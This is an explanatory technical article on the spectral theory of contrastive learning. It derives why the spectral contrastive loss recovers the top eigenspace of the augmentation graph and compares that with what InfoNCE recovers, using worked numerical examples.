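# Spectral contrastive learning: why contrastive losses recover a top eigenspace, and what that means for downstream tasks

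## What does contrastive learning train, and what is a spectral decomposition?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data, using pairs of items that occur together, such as two pieces of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. The network learns to give these pairs higher scores than random pairs. Many large image and image-text models start from this method (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*). "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix, which is its set of eigenvalues. The spectral theory of contrastive learning holds that, in the ideal case, the network's outputs amount to the leading eigenvectors of a very large matrix of pair frequencies.

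### Pairs, embeddings and the InfoNCE loss

For images alone, the standard example is SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR takes two random crops of each photograph, resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them. The two resulting views form a positive pair. Given one view, called the anchor, the network must tell its partner apart from the negatives, which are views of the other photographs in the batch. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each anchor has 16,382 negatives. Nobody checks that a negative shows something different, so a dog's negatives may include other dogs. In the theory, a negative is an independent draw.

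An encoder is a network f that turns an item x into a list of k numbers, its embedding f(x). The score of a pair is usually the inner product of the two embeddings, s(x,x') = f(x)ᵀf(x'), which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. SimCLR first scales every embedding to length one, which keeps scores between −1 and 1. It also uses a projection head, which the simplest theory leaves out. This small extra network compresses the main network's 2,048 outputs to 128 numbers, and the loss is computed on those 128. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the 2,048 outputs, so the loss acts only indirectly on the embedding people use.

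Images with captions need two encoders, one for images and one for text, with outputs of the same length. The best-known system of this type is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, they trained the encoders to match every image to its caption and every caption to its image.

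Both systems use a version of the InfoNCE loss. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained networks to pick out the true continuation of, for instance, a speech recording from a set of decoys. Take an anchor x, its partner x⁺, and a list of candidates x₁, …, x_N made up of x⁺ and m = N − 1 negatives. Then

InfoNCE = −E [ log ( exp(s(x,x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x,xⱼ)/τ) ) ]

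where the sum runs over all N candidates. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to the right candidate. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the classifier reacts to differences in score.

Suppose there are three candidates, the partner with score 0.8 and two negatives with scores 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5 the exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95, e^1.0 = 2.72 and e^0.2 = 1.22. They sum to 8.89, so the partner gets probability 4.95/8.89 = 0.557 and the loss is −log 0.557 = 0.59. Assigning equal probabilities to all three would give a loss of log 3 = 1.10. At τ = 0.1 the same scores give the partner probability 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The temperature also affects how strongly the gradient pushes down each negative's score, because the push is proportional to that negative's probability. The closer negative receives about 69%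 of the total push at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and caps the score multiplier 1/τ at 100.

### Three ways to judge an embedding

Researchers judge embeddings by how easy they make downstream tasks. A low contrastive loss is not the goal, because matching image crops is not useful on its own.

The most common test is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings with labelled examples. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define the probe error as the error of the best weight matrix B, with one column per class, when the prediction is the class with the largest entry of f(x)ᵀB. They also prove that if all embeddings are multiplied by an invertible k×k matrix Q, multiplying the probe's weights by Q⁻¹ leaves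 its predictions unchanged. Any two sets of k features with the same span therefore have the same probe error, which is why the theory is about finding a subspace.

The probe measures what a linear classifier can extract from an embedding, which can be less than the embedding contains. On recognising speech sounds, a linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy with the embeddings of van den Oord and colleagues, while a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%. When Chen and colleagues altered images with only one kind of transformation, the network could pick out positive pairs almost perfectly, but its embeddings still did poorly under a linear probe. They conjecture that crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so the network can solve the training task by matching colours. Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its default strength to the full default raised probe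 accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, only the names of the classes. Radford and colleagues embed a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." for every class, embed the image, and choose the class whose sentence scores highest. This is a linear probe whose weights are the sentence embeddings from the text encoder. A probe trained on plenty of labels gives a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy. On ImageNet, the sentence template beat bare class names by 1.3 points. A bare name can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which appears in ImageNet as both a bird and a machine.

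In retrieval, a system takes a query, such as a caption, and returns items ranked by score. Li and colleagues measure retrieval quality as the probability that a relevant item outranks an irrelevant one for the same query, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Retrieval and zero-shot classification both use the scores directly, so stretching the embeddings by an arbitrary Q can ruin their results, even though it does not harm a linear probe. A guarantee about the subspace alone is therefore weaker for these two tasks than for the probe.

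### Eigenvectors and the best low-rank approximation

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix M with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 4 and 2.

The singular value decomposition does the same job for any matrix, including a rectangular one with images as rows and captions as columns. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

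M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The σ's are the singular values. For a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, such as the example, u and v coincide and the singular values are the eigenvalues.

Now suppose we can keep only k pieces. By the Eckart-Young theorem (1936), keeping those with the largest singular values gives the smallest possible sum of squared errors, which equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. In the example with k = 1, we keep the piece for (1, 1), which is the matrix with 2 in every cell. Each cell of M is then off by 1, so the total squared error is 4 = 2². Keeping the piece for (1, −1) instead would leave an error of 16 = 4².

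If the rows of a matrix F are the k-dimensional embeddings of all items, the table of all scores is FFᵀ, which has rank at most k however large the table is. If training amounts to fitting a fixed target table by least squares, the Eckart-Young theorem determines the best-fitting FFᵀ.

### From pair counts to the density ratio

The target table comes from counting pairs. In a small example, training yields only four distinct views, and 400 positive pairs are distributed as follows (some photographs show both animals).

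| | dog's face | dog's body | cat's face | cat's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog's face | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| dog's body | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| cat's face | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| cat's body | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Dividing by 400 gives the joint probability p(x,x'). Each row holds 100 pairs, so each view has probability p(x) = 1/4, and pure chance would put 25 pairs in every cell. The density ratio compares the actual frequency with chance:

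r(x,x') = p(x,x') / (p(x)p(x'))

The ratio r is 2 for a view paired with itself, 1.2 for two different views of the same animal, and 0.4 for a dog with a cat. The logarithm of r is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is 0.69, 0.18 and −0.92 for these pairs. PMI is positive when a pair occurs more often than it would by chance.

The normalised co-occurrence matrix has entries p(x,x') / √(p(x)p(x')), where the denominator keeps entries from being large just because the items are frequent. In the example the entries are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. When there are too many items to list, we can use the co-occurrence operator T, which takes a function g and returns its average value on the partner of x: (Tg)(x) = E[g(x') | x]. The matrix and the operator have the same eigenvalues, and multiplying an eigenfunction of T by √p(x) gives the corresponding eigenvector of the matrix.

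The top eigenvalue is always 1, and the constant function is an eigenfunction for it. In the example, the next eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates dog from cat, with γ₂ = 0.6. The remaining two eigenvalues are both 0.2, and their eigenvectors separate face from body within each animal. For an eigenfunction g whose average square is 1, the mean squared change between the two members of a positive pair is 2(1 − γ), so features with large eigenvalues change little on average within a pair.

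With k = 2, the best approximation keeps the constant and the dog-cat feature. It replaces both 0.5 and 0.3 with 0.4 and leaves 0.1 unchanged. The two dog views get identical embeddings, and so do the two cat views. One labelled dog and one labelled cat would be enough to train a perfect probe for species. No number of labels would let a probe tell face from body, because the face and body views of each species have the same embedding.

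### Older forms of the same idea

Spectral clustering already used eigenvectors in this way. As *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the method, the analyst joins similar data points in a weighted graph, normalises the weights by each point's total, gives each point k new coordinates taken from k eigenvectors, and then runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those coordinates. The reason this works is clearest when the graph has k disconnected parts, because the leading eigenvectors then span the indicator functions of those parts. HaoChen and colleagues take augmented images as the points and positive-pair probabilities as the weights, call the result the augmentation graph, and describe contrastive learning as "a parametric form of spectral clustering". The network replaces a table of coordinates that would need a row for every possible image. They designed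 a new objective, the spectral contrastive loss, to make the correspondence with spectral clustering exact.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace canonical correlation analysis to Harold Hotelling, who in 1936 looked for the weighted sums of two sets of measurements, such as schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores, that correlate most strongly. The nonlinear version allows any functions in place of weighted sums. *PEIRA* (2026) defines it as finding k functions U of one item and k functions V of its partner that maximise E[U(x)ᵀV(x')], where the functions in each set must be orthonormal. The solution is the top k singular functions of the density ratio. If the constant function is allowed, it always comes first, as *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) proves. Karakasis and Saad warn that a high correlation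 between two transformed views shows that the transformations agree, but a rich enough class of transformations can create that agreement. The same warning applies to contrastive learning.

The closest relative comes from language. word2vec, a popular program of the 2010s, learns a vector for each word and each context word by telling real neighbours in text from random ones. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what it computes. The program models the probability that a pair is real as σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with m random contexts for each real one. Collecting all terms for one word-context pair gives

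(observed count) · log σ(s) + m · (count expected by chance) · log σ(−s)

and setting the derivative to zero gives e^s = r/m, so the best score is s = PMI − log m. A model that never mentions PMI factorises a PMI matrix.

That result assumes that every score can take its best value independently of the others, which requires a very large k. For realistic k, Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec solves a weighted problem in which errors on frequent pairs count more, and Eckart-Young does not cover weighted errors. In their experiments on English Wikipedia, with 15 negatives per pair and k = 1,000, word2vec came within 6% of the best possible value of its own objective, while a truncated singular value decomposition of a PMI matrix (with negative entries set to zero) was 265% away from it. The decomposition's vectors still did better on word similarity, but worse on analogies.

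Another defect of PMI is that it is minus infinity for any pair that never occurs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on the more recent result that models like word2vec learn the top eigenvectors of a matrix with entries 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). Each entry is close to log r when r is near 1 (at r = 1.2 both are 0.18) and equals −2 when r is 0. The paper uses this matrix to explain, for example, why word vectors for the months lie on a circle.

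These precedents leave two questions open for modern contrastive learning. The first is which subspace training finds. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, describe contrastive learning as factorising either the density ratio or its logarithm, PMI, depending on the form of the score, and taking the logarithm of each entry generally changes a matrix's eigenvectors. The second question is why that subspace should help with labels not used in training. The four-view embedding, for example, makes it trivial to separate dogs from cats but impossible to separate faces from bodies.

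## Why does the spectral contrastive loss recover the top eigenspace?

Which subspace contrastive training finds depends on the loss, and for one loss the answer is exact. HaoChen and colleagues built that loss backwards. They started from the eigenvectors they wanted, wrote down a least-squares problem that has those eigenvectors as its solution, and rearranged the problem until only averages over pairs remained. They ended up with

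L = −2 E[s(x,x⁺)] + E[s(x,x⁻)²]

where x and x⁺ form a positive pair, x⁻ is an independent draw, and the score is s(x,x') = f(x)ᵀf(x'). The loss falls when positive pairs score high. It rises when independent pairs have scores far from zero, in either direction.

### The augmentation graph

The nodes of the augmentation graph are all the views that augmentation could produce from any photograph in the population, including photographs nobody has collected. HaoChen and colleagues first assume that there are finitely many views. The number may be astronomically large, and their bounds do not depend on it. The weight of the edge between x and x' is

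p(x,x') = E[ A(x|x̄) A(x'|x̄) ]

where the average runs over random photographs x̄, and A(x|x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns x̄ into x. This is the probability that a positive pair turns out to be (x,x'). The weights therefore add up to 1, and the total weight at a node is p(x), the frequency of that view.

Suppose there are two equally likely photographs. Augmentation turns the first into view 1 or view 2, and the second into view 2 or view 3, with probability 1/2 each. The pair (1,2) has weight 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. View 2 pairs with itself with probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, since either photograph can yield it. Views 1 and 3 never form a pair, but view 2 connects them. HaoChen and colleagues expect the same on a large scale. Two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of other French bulldogs, each close to the next, links them. A crop of a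 cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of essentially zero.

The augmentations determine the graph. If they only add slight random noise, edges join only points that lie close together, and the graph is essentially the proximity graph that older spectral methods built from distances. Those methods needed an explicit distance or similarity function. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) point out in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* that the choice of augmentations defines such a function implicitly, and that training needs only sampled views and never has to evaluate the function.

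### From eigenvectors to an average over pairs

The normalised adjacency matrix Ā of this graph, also called the normalised co-occurrence matrix, has entries p(x,x') / √(p(x)p(x')). Classical spectral embedding would compute its k leading eigenvectors v₁, …, v_k and place them as the columns of a matrix. Row x of that matrix would give the k numbers representing view x, but the matrix would be far too large to store.

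HaoChen and colleagues first replace the eigenvector computation with a minimisation:

minimise ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² over all matrices F with one row per view and k columns,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the solutions are

F = [√γ₁ v₁, …, √γ_k v_k] R

for any k×k rotation R (reflections count too). R is free because FRRᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ.

This step needs Ā to have no negative eigenvalues, since FFᵀ has none. Johnson and colleagues show that Ā meets this condition by writing it as BᵀB, where B has one row per photograph and entries √p(x̄) A(x|x̄) / √p(x). A matrix of this form never has a negative eigenvalue. The argument relies on drawing both views independently from the same photograph with the same augmentations. If a sampler instead cut each photograph into left and right halves and always paired the two halves, in random order, a dataset of one photograph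 would give Ā rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1. No single encoder could fit the −1, however large its k, but two separate encoders could.

Each entry of FFᵀ is the inner product of two rows, u_xᵀu_x', so the objective is a sum over pairs of views. HaoChen and colleagues now substitute u_x = √p(x) f(x), where f is a neural network. The squared difference for one pair expands into

p(x,x')² / (p(x)p(x')) − 2 p(x,x') f(x)ᵀf(x') + p(x)p(x') (f(x)ᵀf(x'))².

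In the middle term the square roots have cancelled. Summing that term over all pairs weights each score by the probability of the positive pair, which gives −2 E[s(x,x⁺)]. Summing the last term weights each squared score by the probability of drawing the two views independently, which gives E[s(x,x⁻)²]. The first term does not contain f. This is their Lemma 3.2: the factorisation objective equals L plus a constant. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) writes the constant out:

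L = ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² − ‖Ā‖².

After the substitution, L no longer requires p(x,x'), which nobody can compute for real images. Averaging the loss terms over a batch of positive pairs and independent pairs gives an unbiased estimate of L. HaoChen and colleagues describe the loss as SimCLR's with two changes. They take the positive pair out of the sum in the denominator, and they replace the logarithm of summed exponentials with an average of squared scores. In practice, the loss trains image encoders about as well as SimCLR's does.

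### The embeddings that reach the minimum

Undoing the substitution means dividing each row of F by √p(x), which turns the eigenvectors of Ā into eigenfunctions φ of the co-occurrence operator T. The best embedding is therefore

f(x) = Rᵀ (√γ₁ φ₁(x), …, √γ_k φ_k(x)).

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes these minimisers as "rescaled eigenfunctions". Because of R, a single output of the network need not match any single eigenfunction; only the span of the k outputs does. The scores, on the other hand, do not depend on R:

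s(x,x') = γ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + … + γ_kφ_k(x)φ_k(x').

The loss leaves only rotations and reflections of the outputs free, and these do not change the scores. This helps with retrieval, which an arbitrary invertible mixing could ruin. However, if γ_k equals γ_{k+1}, the k-th place is a tie, and different minimisers can span different subspaces.

Dividing by √p(x) stretches the embeddings of rare views more than those of common ones, but Lemma 3.1 of HaoChen and colleagues shows that this does not affect the probe's error. If the probe gives a view class scores of 0.3 and 0.1, multiplying the view's embedding by 4 changes them to 1.2 and 0.4, so the predicted class stays the same. This holds for any positive factor, even if the factor differs between views. An invertible mixing of the outputs is also harmless, so the eigenvector matrix and the trained embedding have the same probe error.

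The lemma compares the best possible probes with weights of any size and no intercept, the fixed number per class that most software adds to the scores. Rescaling the features can change the predictions of a probe that has an intercept, or of one trained on few labels with a penalty on large weights. Johnson and colleagues regard the division by √p(x) as an advantage because it makes the features orthonormal on average over the data, so that E[φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x)] = 0 for i ≠ j and E[φᵢ(x)²] = 1. The raw eigenvectors are orthonormal only when every possible view counts equally, however rare it is.

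Dividing by √p(x) also makes the leading feature easy to interpret. In the three-view graph above, the leading eigenvector of Ā is (0.50, 0.71, 0.50), which is √p(x), so the division gives (1, 1, 1). Every graph has this constant eigenfunction because the average of 1 over a view's partners is 1.

Dai, Li and Schuurmans (2026), in *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to prove in one line that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. If E[g(x)²] = 1, then over positive pairs

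E[g(x)g(x⁺)] ≤ √( E[g(x)²] E[g(x⁺)²] ) = 1,

and for an eigenfunction the left side is its eigenvalue.

The network thus uses one of its k dimensions for a feature that is the same for every input. In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) leaves the constant out of the target subspace because a probe with an intercept already contains it. The probe of HaoChen and colleagues has no intercept, so the constant feature can serve as one.

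The eigenvalues also give the lowest loss that k dimensions allow. By Eckart-Young, the smallest value of ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² is the sum of the discarded γᵢ². Subtracting ‖Ā‖², the sum of all the γᵢ², leaves

lowest L = −(γ₁² + … + γ_k²).

Since γ₁ = 1 and no eigenvalue exceeds 1, this lies between −1 and −k. A 128-dimensional embedding reaches −128 only if 128 eigenvalues equal 1, which requires a graph with at least 128 parts with no edges between them.

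### The chi-squared identity

The same algebra works on scores alone, without any matrix, and shows what the loss measures. Take averages over independent pairs, which have probability p(x)p(x'). Multiplying a score by the density ratio r changes that probability into p(x,x'), so the average of s·r over independent pairs is the average of s over positive pairs. Expanding the square then gives

E[(s − r)²] = E[s²] − 2 E[s(x,x⁺)] + E[r²],

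and therefore

L = E[(s − r)²] − E[r²],

with (s − r)², s² and r² all averaged over independent pairs. Johnson and colleagues complete the square in this way to show that, with no restriction on the score, the minimum is at s = r.

The term E[r²] explains the loss's other name. The average of r over independent pairs is 1, because it is the sum of p(x,x') over all pairs. So E[(r − 1)²] = E[r²] − 1. The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution of positive pairs and the product of the marginals. It measures how far the two views are from being independent, and it is zero only if they are. Hence

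E[r²] = 1 + χ²,

and the lowest loss any score could reach is −(1 + χ²). The excess contrastive risk of a score s is what remains, E[(s − r)²]. This is an equality: a score whose loss is 0.05 above the unrestricted minimum has a mean squared error of exactly 0.05 as an estimate of the density ratio.

Dai and colleagues reach the same loss from the divergence itself. A standard variational formula writes the chi-squared divergence as the largest value that a certain expression can take over all functions of a pair, and inserting the score into the formula gives

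2 E[s(x,x⁺)] − E[s(x,x⁻)²] − 1 ≤ χ².

The left side is −L − 1, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the dependence between the two views. If an encoder gives every view the same unit-length embedding, then s = 1 everywhere, the loss is −1, and the bound is zero.

*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) uses the name "χ²-contrastive loss" for a slightly different formula. It subtracts the anchor's average score over independent partners from each score, then takes half the spectral loss of these centred scores. Adding the same number to all of an anchor's scores then doesn't change the loss. The target becomes r − 1, the density ratio without its constant eigenfunction, so no dimension is needed to represent that eigenfunction.

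The identity also shows why the spectral loss has an exact solution and word2vec does not. Both methods weight the errors on pairs, but word2vec's weights combine real and chance counts. In the spectral loss, the squared error for (x,x') has weight p(x)p(x'), a factor for the row times a factor for the column. The substitution u_x = √p(x) f(x) multiplies each row and column by the square root of its factor, which turns the weighted problem into an unweighted one. The target r also stays finite for pairs that never occur, unlike PMI. However, errors on rare views have little effect on the loss. If two views are each ten times rarer than average, an error on that pair has a hundredth of the usual weight.

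### A four-view example

Suppose there are four equally likely views, two from class A and two from class B, and the normalised matrix is

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Because the views are equally likely, each row also gives the probability of each possible partner for a view. The partner comes from the same class 90% of the time. The density ratio is four times each entry: 2 for a view with itself, 1.6 for two different views of the same class, and 0.2 for views of different classes.

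Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) returns the same vector, so its eigenvalue is 1. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8 in the first two places and −0.8 in the last two, so this vector has eigenvalue 0.8, and the signs of its entries separate the classes. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and each separates the two views within one class.

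The lowest loss for an embedding that keeps a given set of features is minus the sum of their squared eigenvalues:

| Features kept | k | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| class feature only | 1 | −0.64 |
| constant only | 1 | −1.00 |
| constant and one within-class feature | 2 | −1.01 |
| constant and class feature | 2 | −1.64 |
| constant, class and one within-class feature | 3 | −1.65 |
| all four | 4 | −1.66 |

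With k = 1 the minimiser is constant, so the embedding is useless. With k = 2 the minimiser gives both A views the embedding (1, 0.894) and both B views (1, −0.894), up to a rotation, where 0.894 ≈ √0.8. A probe needs only the sign of the second coordinate to separate A from B. With k = 3 the third and fourth eigenvalues are tied, so the extra dimension may distinguish A1 from A2, B1 from B2, or some mixture of the two.

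We can check the loss of −1.64 directly. The scores are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 within a class and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 across classes. Positive pairs average 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. Half of all independent pairs fall within a class, so the average squared score is 0.5 × 3.24 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1.64. The loss is −2 × 1.64 + 1.64 = −1.64.

With no limit on k, the score can equal r everywhere, and the loss is −E[r²] = −1.66. The chi-squared divergence is therefore E[r²] − 1 = 0.66. The two-dimensional scores are 1.8 where r is 2 or 1.6, so they are off by 0.2 on half of the independent pairs. Their mean squared error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, which is the gap between the two losses.

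The two eigenvalues of 0.1 come from the dependence that remains between views once the class is known. Some earlier analyses of contrastive learning assumed that two views are independent given the label. HaoChen and colleagues object that two augmentations of one dog photograph resemble each other far more than augmentations of two different dogs do. Under independence, every within-class entry in the table would be 0.45, the last two eigenvalues would be zero, and two dimensions would reproduce r exactly. The spectral derivation allows for the dependence and shows which features are lost first when there are too few dimensions.

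The calculation used no labels. The class feature comes second because only 10% of partners cross between classes. If a fraction ε of partners crossed, with the within-class difference still 0.1, the class eigenvalue would be 1 − 2ε. Above ε = 0.45 it would drop below 0.1, and the best two-dimensional embedding would discard the class and keep a within-class feature. With no crossing, the class eigenvalue would be 1 and the graph would split into two disconnected parts. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes this correspondence using the graph's Laplacian, whose eigenvalues are 1 − γ. Eigenfunctions with small Laplacian eigenvalues correspond to nearly disconnected clusters. The guarantee for the linear probe also assumes that the labels of a real task follow such clusters.

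Johnson and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues using a chain that moves from a view to a random partner, then to a random partner of that one, and so on. After t steps, the expected value of an eigenfunction is γᵗ times its starting value. In the example, three steps leave 51% of the class feature and 0.1% of a within-class feature. They illustrate this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an augmentation that keeps only 10, 20 or 50 pixels of an image. The weaker the augmentation, the more slowly the chain lost information about its starting point, and the closer the eigenvalues were to 1.

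### Continuous data

When the views form a continuum, sums become integrals and the matrix becomes the operator T, which acts on functions with a finite mean square. Such an operator may not have eigenfunctions. A compact symmetric operator, like a symmetric matrix, has orthonormal eigenfunctions, and its eigenvalues can accumulate only at zero. Dai and colleagues assume only compactness. HaoChen and colleagues, like Zhai, use the stronger Hilbert-Schmidt condition, under which the squares of the eigenvalues have a finite sum.

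That sum is E[r²], the constant in the loss. The Hilbert-Schmidt condition therefore holds exactly when the chi-squared divergence between positive and independent pairs is finite. Without it, the lowest loss would fall without limit as k grew.

HaoChen and colleagues guarantee the condition by assuming that the density ratio r never exceeds some number B. E[r²] equals the average of r over positive pairs, so it is at most B. B can be any finite number because their bounds do not depend on its size.

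The theory does not require the density ratio to be bounded, as a standard Gaussian example shows. Let each original be a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let augmentation add independent normal noise of variance 1. Two views of the same original then have correlation 1/2, and the eigenfunctions of T are polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2, ..., with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/4, .... The density ratio is unbounded because two views far out in the same tail are much more likely to occur as a positive pair than as independent draws. But the squared eigenvalues have a finite sum, 4/3, so the theory still applies. A two-dimensional embedding learns the constant function and the value of the view itself, with a loss of −1.25 against an unrestricted minimum of −1.33.

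The condition fails when the augmentation does nothing. Zhai notes that if the second item of the pair is a copy of the first, every eigenvalue is 1, and on an infinite set T is not Hilbert-Schmidt. Because the eigenvalues are all equal, there is no top eigenspace to find. Weak augmentations come close to this case. In the normal example, noise of variance 0.01 raises the correlation to 0.99 and the sum of squared eigenvalues to about 51, so a small embedding captures little of the ratio. At the other extreme, if the two items are independent, only the constant function has a nonzero eigenvalue and there is nothing to learn.

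### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation uses the population loss, which averages over all possible photographs, and the result changes greatly for a training set. HaoChen and colleagues note that two photographs in a real dataset almost never share a view, so a graph built from the dataset alone would have almost no edges between photographs. Its matrix would split into one block per photograph, each with an eigenvalue of 1. With n photographs and k < n, any k-dimensional subspace of these n tied features reaches the lowest possible loss, −k. If each embedding could be chosen freely, placing two dogs near each other would not help minimize the training loss. The edges that join the dogs exist only in the population graph, and a trained encoder can reflect them only because a network cannot choose its outputs for different images independently.

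The derivation also relies on HaoChen and colleagues' assumption that the network can represent at least one global minimiser of the population loss. This is a strong assumption, though weaker than requiring the network to express r itself, since a rank-k approximation is enough. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* shows that if the encoder can only combine a fixed set of features linearly, the loss factorises a projection of the matrix onto those features, and this projection can have different leading eigenvectors. Even a routine design choice can break the assumption. For example, SimCLR scales embeddings to length one, so no raw score can exceed 1, but the four-view example needs within-class scores of 1.8.

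Finally, training has to reach the minimum. The lemmas identify the minimisers but do not show that an optimiser finds one. The loss is quadratic in the scores but not convex in the embeddings. In the four-view example, f and −f both have a loss of −1.64, while their midpoint, f = 0, has a loss of 0. The gradient at f = 0 is also zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move.

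## What does InfoNCE recover, and is it the same eigenspace?

SimCLR and CLIP train with InfoNCE rather than the spectral loss. The optimal InfoNCE score is the temperature times the logarithm of the density ratio, while the optimal spectral score is the ratio itself. Because the logarithm is increasing, the two losses rank candidates identically when the number of dimensions is unlimited. With only k dimensions, the model must drop some features, and the logarithm can change which ones. The two losses agree when the members of a positive pair depend on each other only weakly, but they can lead to different subspaces when the dependence is strong.

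### The score that minimises InfoNCE

The proof is simplest with an unlimited supply of negatives. In their paper on statistical consistency, Li and colleagues write the loss as

L(s) = τ E[ log E exp( (s(x,x') − s(x,x⁺)) / τ ) ]

where the inner average runs over independent draws x' and the outer one over positive pairs. With a large number m of negatives, the InfoNCE loss is approximately log m + L/τ, so the same scores minimise both.

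For a fixed anchor x, the scores define a probability distribution over possible partners:

q(x'|x) = p(x') exp(s(x,x')/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(s(x,x')/τ) over independent draws. Rearranging gives s(x,x⁺)/τ − log Z(x) = log( q(x⁺|x) / p(x⁺) ). The left side is the quantity inside L, up to a factor of −τ. Comparing q with the true distribution of partners, p(x'|x), then splits the loss into two parts:

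L(s) = −τ E[ log r(x,x⁺) ] + τ E[ KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ) ].

The first part does not contain the score. It is −τ times the average PMI of positive pairs, which is the mutual information between the two items. The second part is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. The loss is therefore lowest exactly when q(x'|x) = p(x'|x), which means

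s(x,x') = τ log r(x,x') + a(x).

The function a(x) can be arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of an anchor's scores multiplies both Z(x) and the numerator of q by the same factor, which leaves q unchanged.

The number of negatives does not affect the target of InfoNCE. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate in a shuffled list is the anchor's partner is proportional to r, the candidate's density ratio with the anchor. InfoNCE is the log loss of a softmax classifier that predicts the partner, so it is lowest when exp(s/τ) is proportional to r.

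| | Spectral loss | InfoNCE (as L above) |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted score | r | τ log r + a(x) |
| Lowest loss | −(1 + χ²) | −τ × mutual information |
| Excess loss | mean squared error in r | τ × average KL divergence |
| Best score for a pair that never occurs | 0 | −∞ |

In practice a(x) is more constrained. If one encoder handles both items, then s(x,x') = s(x',x), so a(x) = a(x') whenever x and x' can form a positive pair. Johnson and colleagues note that this leaves one free constant for each connected part of the augmentation graph. CLIP's loss has the same effect because it runs in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image.

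### Small scores

Let u = s/τ, and let ũ be u minus the anchor's average over independent partners. This subtraction leaves InfoNCE unchanged. When ũ is small, the logarithm of the average of exp(ũ) is close to half the average of ũ², because ũ itself averages to zero. So

L/τ ≈ −E[ũ(x,x⁺)] + ½ E[ũ(x,x⁻)²] = ½ ( −2 E[ũ(x,x⁺)] + E[ũ(x,x⁻)²] ).

To second order, InfoNCE is half the spectral loss on centred scores. This is Lin and Mei's χ²-contrastive loss, whose target is r − 1. InfoNCE's target is log r, which is approximately r − 1 when r is near 1.

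The approximation holds at the minimum only if nearly all density ratios are close to 1. It is still fairly accurate in the four-view example, where r runs from 0.2 to 2. The lowest value of L/τ there is −0.37, and the second-order formula gives −0.33. At r = 18, however, log r is 2.9, far from r − 1 = 17.

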